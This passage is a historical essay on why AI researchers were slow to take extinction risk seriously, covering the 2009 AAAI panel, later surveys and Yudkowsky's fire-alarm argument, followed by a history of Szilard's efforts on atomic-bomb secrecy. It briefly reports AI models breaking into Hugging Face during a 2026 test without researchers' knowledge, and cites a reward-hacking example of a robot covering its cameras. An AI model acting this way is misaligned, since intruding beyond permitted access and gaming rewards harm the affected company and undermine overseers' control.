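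Selman, one of the five, explained what had changed since 2009. In his slides in *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that the panel had seen no great urgency, partly because the warnings came from outside AI and seemed alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. He gave several reasons, but the main one was that machine perception had finally started to work. Researchers had spent decades on reasoning and planning methods that assumed a machine already knew what was in front of it, and now they could supply that knowledge.

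Within a week of the meeting, more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed an open letter asking for research on making AI robust and beneficial. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, names Horvitz, Dietterich and Margaret Boden among them, all three from the AAAI panel. Funding soon followed, with the Future of Life Institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announcing that AI researchers could apply for grants from 22 January.

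In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and three colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which restated some of the old worries as problems in machine learning. In one example, a cleaning robot that is rewarded whenever it sees no mess might cover its cameras. This illustrates Wiener's point about purpose with a problem that a graduate student could study through experiments. The first workshop on AI safety at a leading machine-learning conference took place the same year.

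Researchers could now work on the subject, but they struggled to persuade their colleagues that it mattered. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who entered the field in these years, used to tell people at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone. They would say that this was cool and describe their own work. In his part of the field, people dismissed Russell as a specialist in the older, rule-based kind of AI. Ng compared the worry to overpopulation on Mars. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known pioneers of deep learning, all played down the danger, though Bengio soon conceded that a few people should think about it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Slides online from The Future of AI*, had hailed 2015 as another extraordinary year for the concern "going mainstream", but that did not happen until about 2023.

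### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023, Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and then he and Bengio both signed the statement on extinction risk. LeCun did not change his mind. In December 2023 he put the chance of catastrophe below 1%, according to a post cited in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*.

Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, reports that for most of the two years before the summer of 2026, people who predicted catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument, while attention went to the economics of AI. Then, in late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

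In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. A colleague who led one of Anthropic's safety teams replied publicly that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knew how to estimate it, the International Business Times reported in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

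Christiano and Amodei, who had co-written *Concrete Problems*, also took part. Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development and for independent evaluators to examine the models.

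### What researchers told the surveys

Surveys are a better guide to what most researchers think than the signatures of prominent people, but their results depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded.

In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They invited 549 people, and 170 replied. The median estimate was a 50% chance by sometime between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. But 115 of the 170 had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on human-level AI, so most respondents were already interested in the subject.

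Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed a more representative sample by writing to researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. It asks about a more demanding milestone, high-level machine intelligence, which is reached when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". It also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the rounds up to 2023. A Hungarian news article, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), covers the latest round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

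| Round | Respondents | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates in the last two columns should be close, since an occupation is made up of tasks, but they are 56 years apart in the latest round and were further apart in earlier ones. Grace and colleagues do not know why, though they note that respondents asked about occupations had first given dates for several specific jobs. The form of the question also affects the answers. In 2023, respondents asked for the year matching a given probability put the 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked for the probability in a given year put it 34 years away.

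No single date in the table is therefore very reliable, but the changes between survey rounds are more so, because AI Impacts kept its wording nearly the same. The forecast date for tasks moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier over the next year, which included the release of ChatGPT.

In the 2023 round some respondents also gave the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question, reports that the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. By December 2024 the median had doubled to 10%, but the mean had risen only to 18.3%. The doubling is a smaller change than it sounds, because people tend to answer in round numbers. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents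 gave at least 10%. If a few more of them had chosen 5%, the median might not have moved.

Researchers were more receptive to Good's argument than the AAAI panel's report would suggest. AI Impacts asked them how likely it was that AI systems doing nearly all research would, within five years, make technological progress more than ten times faster. The median answer was "even chance" in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2016 survey came only seven years after the panel and well before ChatGPT. Respondents were more doubtful about a sudden leap. In 2023 they gave a median 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of reaching high-level machine intelligence.

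Low response rates limit what these surveys can show. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a rate of 10%, before removing people it had invited by mistake. Suppose half of those who replied put the risk at 10% or more. The share among everyone invited would be about 5% if all the non-respondents would have put the risk below 10%, and about 95% if they would all have put it at 10% or more. Neither extreme is plausible, and Grace and colleagues found in the earlier rounds that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. But AI Impacts can compare groups only by things it knows about non-respondents, such as where they publish, so it cannot tell whether worried people were more likely to reply.

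Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question, the mean answer was 50.5%, three times that of the AI researchers. The latest round may be biased in the opposite direction, since its authors think it includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences that AI Impacts draws on. It was also carried out a year and a half before the incidents of 2026.

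### Which explanations fit the dates?

The simplest explanation for the delay is that machines were too weak to be dangerous. If so, researchers should have begun to worry when machines improved, even without a new argument. That is roughly what happened after 2009. Selman attributed the change to machine perception, the forecasts jumped after ChatGPT, and Hinton and Bengio changed their minds although the main arguments had been in print for years. The explanation works less well for the 1960s. Some leading researchers then expected machines to match people within a decade or two, so they should have been alarmed, but apart from Good, hardly any of them were.

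**Failed forecasts.** Broken promises may have made researchers wary of all grand claims, including frightening ones. That would explain the mood of 2009, after two AI winters, but not why researchers were unreceptive before the first winter, in the mid-1970s. Samuel dismissed Wiener's warnings in 1960, when the field was four years old and had few failed forecasts behind it.

**Science fiction.** The AAAI panel complained about novels and films, and Müller and Bostrom met the same attitude a few years later. If researchers were mainly put off by the association with fiction, they should have listened once a respected colleague made the case soberly. Russell's warnings from 2013 were close to an ideal test of this, and the result was mixed. He helped bring senior researchers to Puerto Rico, but many deep-learning researchers found a different reason to ignore him. The association with fiction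 also cannot explain why opinion changed, because the films did not go away when it did.

One explanation is that researchers build careers by publishing on problems they can make progress on, and the danger offered few of these until 2016. This fits the growth of AI safety as a research field, which sped up after *Concrete Problems*. It does not explain the alarm of 2023, because Hinton and Bengio's worry did not come from finding a problem they could solve. The AAAI panel had also named a workable topic in 2009, the verification of complex systems, but this created no urgency.

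**Careers and money.** The grants of January 2015 came about a year and a half before *Concrete Problems*, as one would expect if researchers had been waiting for funds. The dates count against the more cynical explanation that researchers kept quiet because their employers profited from AI. Selman listed commercial investment on an unprecedented scale among the causes of recent progress, so the reward for silence was growing in the same years as concern, and DeepMind's founders helped to organise the meeting. Money may still affect what people say publicly. Hinton spoke out after leaving Google, and Coxon after resigning from Anthropic. In the post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon claimed that senior people voice fear in private and choose their words in public "to sound sensible". He is a single witness with a strong opinion, but he had worked at both OpenAI and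 Anthropic.

The people who worried most had their own institutions. Ahmed and colleagues, whose work is discussed in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, studied them as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. They examined the group's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Members could learn about the danger, find a job working on it and publish the results without going through a university department. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that this freed them from academia's drawbacks but may also have deprived them of some of its strengths. Outsiders had less reason to read the work, and the people producing it had less need to convince them.

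If isolation caused the delay, many AI researchers should be unfamiliar with the arguments, and those who know them should be more worried. Severin Field tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He wrote to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. They tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control and switch off or as an agent that might develop drives of its own. 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the current name for the pattern that Omohundro described in 2008, or had only heard the name. Respondents who knew the term were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks.

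Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but his results give this only modest support. The correlation between familiarity and that belief was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field also had his respondents read a short passage, either from one of three texts on the dangers of advanced technology, including Joy's article from 2000, or from a news story that did not mention the danger. Their opinions barely changed. A few minutes of reading is a weak treatment, but if ignorance were the main obstacle, one would expect it to have some effect.

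Isolation may well have prolonged the delay between the 1990s, when the separate community formed, and the open letter, which appeared within days of that community's first big meeting with AI researchers. But it cannot explain why so little happened earlier, when Turing spoke on the BBC and Wiener published in *Science*.

The weakness of the machines best explains when researchers took up the warnings, and the failed forecasts and the isolation probably prolonged the delay. None of these explains the first twenty years. The most likely reason for the delay in that period is that the warnings did not explain in any detail why a machine without malice would resist its makers.

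### Was there ever going to be an alarm?

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, published in October 2017, Yudkowsky argued that any researchers waiting for machines to become impressive would not recognise the moment when it came. He was writing about AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time.

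Yudkowsky concluded that people in such a room are more afraid of looking foolish than of wasting their time. A fire alarm solves this problem because everybody hears it and knows that the others have heard it, so anyone can leave without embarrassment. It works even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false.

He thought AI would never produce such a signal, because whenever a machine does something impressive, people can reply that the task was easier than it looked. This was largely true of chess, which IBM's Deep Blue mastered in 1997 with methods of little use for anything else. Researchers could not rely on their own experience either. They tended to call human-level AI distant because they did not know how to build it, their work was hard, and current systems made stupid mistakes. But work at the frontier is always hard, so most of them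 would feel much the same until shortly before someone succeeded.

He also doubted that the confident forecasts were based on any real model of progress. At one conference he asked a panel of eminent researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two offered tentative answers. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his conclusion that people who wait for a clear sign will act too late to help much or, in the average case, "not act at all until after it's essentially over".

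Etzioni, a member of the AAAI panel, took the opposite view. In 2020 he proposed watching for "canaries", intermediate achievements such as fully self-driving cars, which he expected would give society ample time to prepare. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether people would agree on what a sign meant, and about how much time would remain once they did.

The response to ChatGPT supports Yudkowsky on the first point. ChatGPT could converse on almost any subject, which was as striking a sign as anyone had proposed, but researchers still disagreed about it. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. The concern then faded from public attention until the incidents of 2026.

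But Yudkowsky went too far when he said that people would never be able to speak of the danger without fear of looking stupid. Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement in May 2023, and anyone who spoke of the danger after that was in their company. The statement was rather like an alarm as Yudkowsky had described one. It added little to what was known about machines, but every researcher could see it and knew that the others had seen it. Within weeks, it changed what people could respectably say.

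The signatories agreed that the risk mattered but not on what anyone should do about it, so the warning mostly led to discussion. A reader who commented on the fire alarm essay had given a good reason to expect this, which is that people obey fire alarms because school drills have taught them what to do. Another reader pointed out that fire alarms exist because fires are common. Nobody has ever seen a superintelligence, so a sceptic who ignores the signs of one is not like someone who ignores smoke filling a room.

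### Was the delay a mistake?

Some critics of the warnings think the delay needs little explanation, because researchers were right to wait. Good's deadline passed without an ultraintelligent machine. No AI catastrophe occurred between 1965 and 2009, and researchers who ignored the subject had more time for work that succeeded. The AAAI panel could also claim some foresight about nearer dangers. Its members imagined malicious software that used learning and reasoning to attack people and organisations, and they recommended research on defences before any such attack had occurred. That looked like good advice in 2026, when AI agents broke into a company's systems.

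This is a fair defence of their priorities, but it does not justify their reassurance. In his 2015 slides, Selman conceded that nobody had predicted the success of deep learning, and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks before it came. If specialists could not foresee the most important advance in their field a few years ahead, they were in no position to tell the public that loss of control was unlikely in the long run, but they could honestly have said that they did not know.

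Other critics say the attention should have gone to harms AI was already causing. Many researchers do worry more about those. In the 2024 round, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. MIT researchers consulted 272 experts in late 2025, who most often named weapons and cyberattacks among their top concerns, followed by the centralisation of power, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The news site Cybernews polled a small sample of 103 researchers in October 2026, and most saw the major risks in how people use AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

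These are reasons to rank loss of control lower today, but they do not justify the earlier neglect. In 2009 the AAAI panel listed privacy, legal liability and malicious use as subjects that needed more investment, so the profession had been neglecting those as well. Researchers who spent time on Good's argument in 1990 would have taken that time from ordinary research on making machines more capable.

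Competition between the two subjects grew once both had staff and funders. Researchers who study AI's present harms and those who study loss of control now work largely apart. Some who study present harms regard talk of extinction as a distraction, or as advertising for the companies that build AI. AI researchers as a whole seem less inclined to choose between the two subjects. In the 2024 survey round, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety, even though far more of them worried about false information than about machines with the wrong goals.

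## What did physicists foresee about the atomic bomb, and what did their early efforts achieve?

Some physicists worried about the atomic bomb, and tried to do something about it, long before anyone could build one. The best known is Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, more than five years before the world learned of fission. People who want scientists to respond early to dangers often cite him as the example to follow. He and his colleagues foresaw a great deal, but it is harder to show that their foresight gave them anything useful to do, or that their actions changed the course of events.

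### From Soddy to "moonshine"

The idea of an atomic weapon is almost as old as the study of radioactivity. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had worked out with Ernest Rutherford how radioactive elements decay, told an audience of British military engineers that all heavy atoms probably held enormous amounts of energy. He said that anyone who learned to release it would have a weapon that could destroy the earth. H. G. Wells drew on Soddy's popular book about radium for his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which countries fight a war with atomic bombs. The bombs give such an advantage to whoever attacks first that the survivors set up a world government to control them. Wells set the scientific breakthrough in 1933.

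Soddy and Wells could describe the weapon because physicists had measured how much energy radioactive atoms give off, but neither man knew how to release it quickly. Rutherford, by 1933 the most eminent nuclear physicist in the world, doubted that anyone would find a way. That September he told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was "talking moonshine".

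Rutherford's dismissal was fair as a statement about the methods of the time. Physicists transformed nuclei by firing positively charged particles at them, which the nuclei repelled. Nearly all the particles missed, and the process used far more energy than it released. Rutherford may also have been less confident than he sounded. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, cites evidence that he privately warned a minister in the War Office that nuclear energy might one day have a decisive effect on war, so he may have been trying to discourage people from looking for a way to release it. Ord concludes that a confident public dismissal by a leading expert is weaker evidence than it seems, whatever the expert thinks in private.

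### Szilard's chain reaction and his patent

Szilard had fled Germany that year and was living in London when he read about Rutherford's speech in *The Times*. By his own account, it irritated him, and he thought of an answer as he crossed a street. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, those two would release four, then eight, and so on. After about 80 doublings, the reaction would have reached as many atoms as there are in a kilogram of uranium. Ord notes that Szilard may have first thought of a reaction in which each neutron frees only one other, so that it continues without growing. But he had read *The World Set Free* the year before and knew what a growing reaction would mean.

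He did not know which element would behave this way, or whether any would. His candidates included beryllium and iodine, according to Hargittai's *Leo Szilard*. Beryllium can release two neutrons after absorbing one, but the reaction consumes about 1.7 million electronvolts (a unit of energy for atoms) per nucleus, so it cannot keep itself going. The fission of one uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electronvolts.

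In 1934 Szilard applied for a British patent on the chain reaction and asked the government to keep it secret. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), part of Katja Grace's investigation of the case for MIRI, Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, explains that the patent claimed only that someone could build a chain reaction if one neutron could trigger a nuclear process that produced more than one. Nobody knew of such a process, and much of the patent relied on hypothetical particles made of two or four neutrons. Wellerstein thinks the physicists who considered Szilard something of a crank in 1934 had reason to.

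It isn't obvious what Szilard wanted the patent to do, since a patent normally makes an invention public. Hargittai thinks he wanted to keep the idea of an atomic bomb from the public. Weart's 1976 article *Scientists with a secret* describes a patent as the only way a scientist could then control how others used his work. Wellerstein thinks Szilard mainly wanted the attention of the authorities, because a secret military patent had to go before security officials and engineers who might pay for the research. Szilard later wrote that, because he had read Wells, he had not wanted the patent to become public, which supports Hargittai's explanation. But the aims are compatible, since he could show the idea to the British government while hiding it from everyone else.

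The patent achieved neither aim. Szilard transferred it to the Admiralty (in 1936 according to Ord, 1934 according to Hargittai), and it played no part in Britain's later decision to study the bomb.

In 1935 Szilard also proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. He predicted that people would find it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". The leading British physicists were unimpressed. They thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he was then considering. They also suspected he had taken out a patent to make money, and they disliked secrecy on principle.

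Szilard, the one person in Britain who knew part of how a bomb would work, made all these approaches in private and was trying to keep what he knew secret. The public warnings had come from Soddy and Wells, who could not explain how to make a bomb work.

### Two people in six years, then three in a week

Fission was the reaction Szilard had been looking for. Physicists had been splitting uranium nuclei without knowing it since 1934, when Enrico Fermi's team in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and concluded that they had made new, heavier elements. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nuclei might be breaking up, but she offered no proof and her suggestion had little influence. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence of the splitting in Berlin, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic physics within weeks.

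By Ord's account, only two people, Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before the news of fission became public in January 1939. Landau thought of it independently in 1934 but did not make much of it. Within about a week of the news, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California had each seen that a chain reaction might be possible.

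Bernstein (1987) points out in *Leo Szilard* that Szilard's idea came five years before the discovery of fission, nine before the first self-sustaining reaction and twelve before the bombing of Hiroshima. Despite this long lead, Szilard could do little for the first five years because physicists did not know which element to test. If somebody had paid him to test them all, he might have discovered fission by accident, but Fermi, a much better experimenter, had missed it in his own experiments with uranium.

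It is also unclear whether an earlier discovery would have been desirable, because the most obvious way to investigate the danger in the 1930s could also have hastened it. Hargittai reports that Szilard was later glad he had not begun his search in Britain, because Germany might then have got the bomb first.

Szilard's forecasts were still very good. Grace published a 72-page study of him in 2015, and MIRI's *New report* summarises its findings, though it notes that they "have not been separately vetted". According to the summary, Szilard foresaw that a chain reaction could work, that a bomb based on one would be thousands of times as powerful as any then in use, and that such weapons might prove critical in the conflict with Germany. But within days of the news, three other physicists had also concluded that a chain reaction could work. Unlike them, Szilard already had a plan in January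 1939 to keep the next results secret.

### The attempt to keep fission secret

Szilard expected Fermi and Joliot-Curie to think of the chain reaction and meant to reach them at once, but a bad cold delayed him. When he approached Fermi, who had just moved to Columbia University in New York, Fermi replied "Nuts!". Szilard later said that both of them had wanted to be conservative, but Fermi, who thought a chain reaction unlikely, took this to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the reaction would work and taking precautions.

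On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and that he would send a cable if the physicists in New York decided to withhold their results. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie. He remarked that every nuclear laboratory was probably working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

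Fermi and Szilard had by then found the same thing. A chain reaction can sustain itself only if, on average, at least one neutron from each fission causes another fission. Some neutrons escape or are absorbed by other atoms, so each fission has to release well over one. The Columbia physicists estimated about two, and the true figure is about 2.5. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Within days Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, were urging Fermi to withhold the papers. Fermi disagreed, but he accepted that he was in a minority and asked the journal to delay publication.

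The French had announced that fission releases neutrons but not how many, so the number could still be kept secret. At the end of March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and friend of one of Joliot-Curie's collaborators, sent the promised cable. He proposed that physicists keep submitting papers to journals, to record who had discovered what, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

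The plan came close to working. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft agreed to support it. A group in Washington that was also studying neutrons from uranium promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such a secret, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait.

Joliot-Curie cabled back that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work. Szilard replied that this work concerned neutrons released some seconds after fission, which were harmless. Joliot-Curie answered that he would publish.

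Weart pieced together Joliot-Curie's reasons for publishing from his collaborators' recollections. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. He and his team did not expect everyone to keep an unprecedented pact not to publish, particularly one that seemed to come from two refugees with only loose ties to Columbia. They wanted to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb, and they might have struggled to raise money for it if others had published first. They also expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union, where physicists surely knew that fission mattered. Most of these are good reasons. The French were wrong about the bomb, but so were Fermi and Bohr, because nobody had yet seriously considered separating out a large amount of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits easily.

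On 22 April, *Nature* printed the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two chemists wrote to the war office. By the end of the month, the war office had a secret nuclear project. Soviet scientists may have written to their academy for the same reason.

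MIRI says that Joliot-Curie's publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. The publication probably determined when they started, but silence in Paris would have been unlikely to delay them for long, given how quickly physicists had thought of the chain reaction. The best counterargument is Weart's observation that only the teams in Paris and New York were then carrying out this difficult experiment. If both had kept quiet, governments might have waited some months longer. The Second World War was less than five months away, so even a short delay could have mattered.

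### What the physicists withheld in 1940

By Weart's account, the more successful half of Szilard's secrecy effort came after Joliot-Curie refused, though MIRI describes the effort as largely over by then. When the war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the neutral United States continued. Szilard asked the U.S. government to act. The only response came in April 1940, when an admiral at a meeting of the government's uranium committee suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

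In February, Szilard had already sent the *Physical Review* a long paper concluding that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and had asked the editor not to print it. He then asked Fermi to keep quiet about his and Herbert Anderson's finding that graphite, a form of carbon, absorbs very few neutrons. The finding mattered because a reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, since slow neutrons are more likely to split uranium nuclei. Fermi lost his temper at the request, and agreed only after George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, repeated it.

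In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a draft paper about uranium-238, the common form of uranium. Turner argued that in a reactor it would turn into a new element, later named plutonium, that neutrons could split. Because plutonium differs chemically from uranium, it is far easier to separate out than uranium-235. Szilard saw that Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb, and Turner agreed to delay publication.

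Weeks later two physicists at Berkeley, who had not made the connection, published the first step of the same process. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was by then writing to journal editors to propose that a committee of physicists vet every paper on fission, and the protests helped his case. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything that American physicists published on the subject. Editors cooperated voluntarily, without government involvement.

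Breit's committee did what its organisers wanted. Whether it slowed Germany depends on what German physicists would have learned from the papers it kept back. Ord compares what the national programmes knew:

| Idea | United States | Britain | Germany | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite makes a good moderator | Measured it correctly in 1940 and withheld the result | Got it wrong until the Americans corrected it | Got it wrong and never found out | Measured it correctly and published in 1940 |
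| A reactor can make plutonium for a bomb | May 1940, withheld | Early 1941 | July 1940 | 1943, from spies |
| A uranium-235 bomb needs fast neutrons | 1941, from the British | 1940 | Apparently never | Worked it out independently |

The graphite measurements are the strongest example in favor of secrecy. German physicists overestimated how many neutrons graphite absorbs, perhaps because their samples were impure. They turned instead to heavy water, a rare form of water, but never got enough of it. Its main source was a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Publishing Fermi's figure could have corrected the Germans' error. But Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement in a prominent American journal that same year, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. They might have missed Fermi's as well, although a paper by the leading expert on neutrons would have been harder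 to overlook.

Turner's paper probably mattered less to Germany, because German physicists independently thought of the plutonium bomb about two months after he did. Soviet physicists did not, so withholding the paper may have slowed a future ally more than the enemy, until Soviet spies obtained the missing information. The secrecy also alerted Soviet physicists, who noticed in 1940 that well-known names had vanished from the American journals and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb.

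MIRI reports that Szilard's efforts "probably slowed the German nuclear project in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. It adds that this may not have mattered much, because the Germans fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Wellerstein nevertheless regards the secrecy campaign as the most important thing Szilard did. The review system it started passed from the physicists to civilian officials and then to the army. The physicists had expected the system to be temporary, but it outlasted the war, and it soon applied to them too.

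### The letter to Roosevelt

While Szilard was trying to keep other governments ignorant, he also tried to alert the American government. In August 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might be working on an atomic bomb. Hargittai gives the usual account, that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb.

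Roosevelt responded by setting up a small Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, a government physicist, to find out whether reactors or bombs were feasible during the war. By about 1941, Wellerstein says, the Americans had decided that bombs were probably too difficult. The United States spent about $15 million on atomic research in the first three years after the committee was set up, and more than a hundred times as much in the next three.

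British research changed their minds. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Britain, calculated that a bomb using fast neutrons would need only "a pound or two" of nearly pure uranium-235. An earlier French estimate of the uranium needed had been at least 13 tons. Frisch and Peierls's figure was much too low, since the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, but it was the first good reason to think that an aircraft could carry such a weapon. They sent the government a secret memorandum, and a committee spent the next year checking and extending their work.

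The committee's report went to Washington in 1941, where Briggs filed it without showing it to his scientists. When no answer came, the physicist Mark Oliphant flew from Britain to find out why. He convinced Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley, and they pressed for a much larger effort. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, took control of the work from Briggs's committee. By the end of 1942 the United States was committed to building the bomb.

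Wellerstein doubts that the timetable would have changed if Szilard and Einstein had never written to Roosevelt. The navy was already looking into fission, and he thinks a similar committee would have formed anyway. He allows that the committee may have kept some physicists on uranium who would otherwise have gone to other war work. MIRI reports that Grace's study found that the letter alerted Roosevelt, but that the committee it produced does not appear to have caused the bomb project's later acceleration. Ord gives Szilard more credit for getting the government involved at all, but he thinks it very unlikely that the Americans could have built a bomb during the war without British help.

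Einstein and Szilard had told President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. Frisch and Peierls later estimated how much uranium it would take, and governments found that estimate much easier to act on than the earlier warning.

### How the scientists lost their say

When Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt in October 1941, he mentioned that in Britain scientists also advised on how to use the weapon. Roosevelt did not want this in America. He gave control of nuclear policy to a small group of senior officials, and Bush told the atomic scientists to build the bomb and not to discuss or suggest policy. Ord thinks this was a big mistake, because the scientists had done much of the best thinking about atomic policy and the politicians had spent very little time on it.

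The scientists continued to think about policy, and in 1944 Fermi and others completed the Jeffries report, which outlined what nuclear energy might mean for the world. Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive Is World* cites the report as a sign that many of the scientists felt responsible for promoting international control.

Bohr wanted the Americans and British to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before they used it. He hoped the three countries could then control it together and avoid an arms race. In 1944 he put this to Winston Churchill, who dismissed it, and to Roosevelt, who seemed to agree. Ord writes that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, but if so, Roosevelt had changed his mind by that September, when he and Churchill agreed to keep the project secret and have Bohr watched. Bohr's plan would have revealed little, since Soviet spies were already inside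 the project, but nobody knows whether Stalin would have cooperated.

Germany surrendered in May 1945, which left Japan as the only possible target. In June a committee of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, with the physicist James Franck as lead drafter, argued in a report that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would make it harder to agree on international control. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to other nations in an uninhabited place. The report did not change the decision to use the bomb on Japan, but the Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* traces a school of thought on controlling nuclear weapons back to it.

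Some physicists, as well as politicians, were an obstacle. The government's committee on the use of the bomb asked four physicists, Lawrence, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, to look for a harmless demonstration that would persuade Japan to surrender. They considered many suggestions and reluctantly reported that none would work.

Szilard changed his mind on this question. In January 1944 he wrote to Bush that nations were unlikely to agree to control uranium unless atomic bombs had been used in the war and the public understood what they could do. But in July 1945 he and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Harry Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the Japanese knew the full terms of surrender and had refused them. It also asked him to consider the danger of an arms race before deciding. The petition went through James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of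 state and opposed it, and it never reached Truman. General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, dismissed many of the signers.

The scientists were right about the arms race. According to *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace*, most experts thought the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build a bomb, with Bush and Groves the prominent exceptions. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

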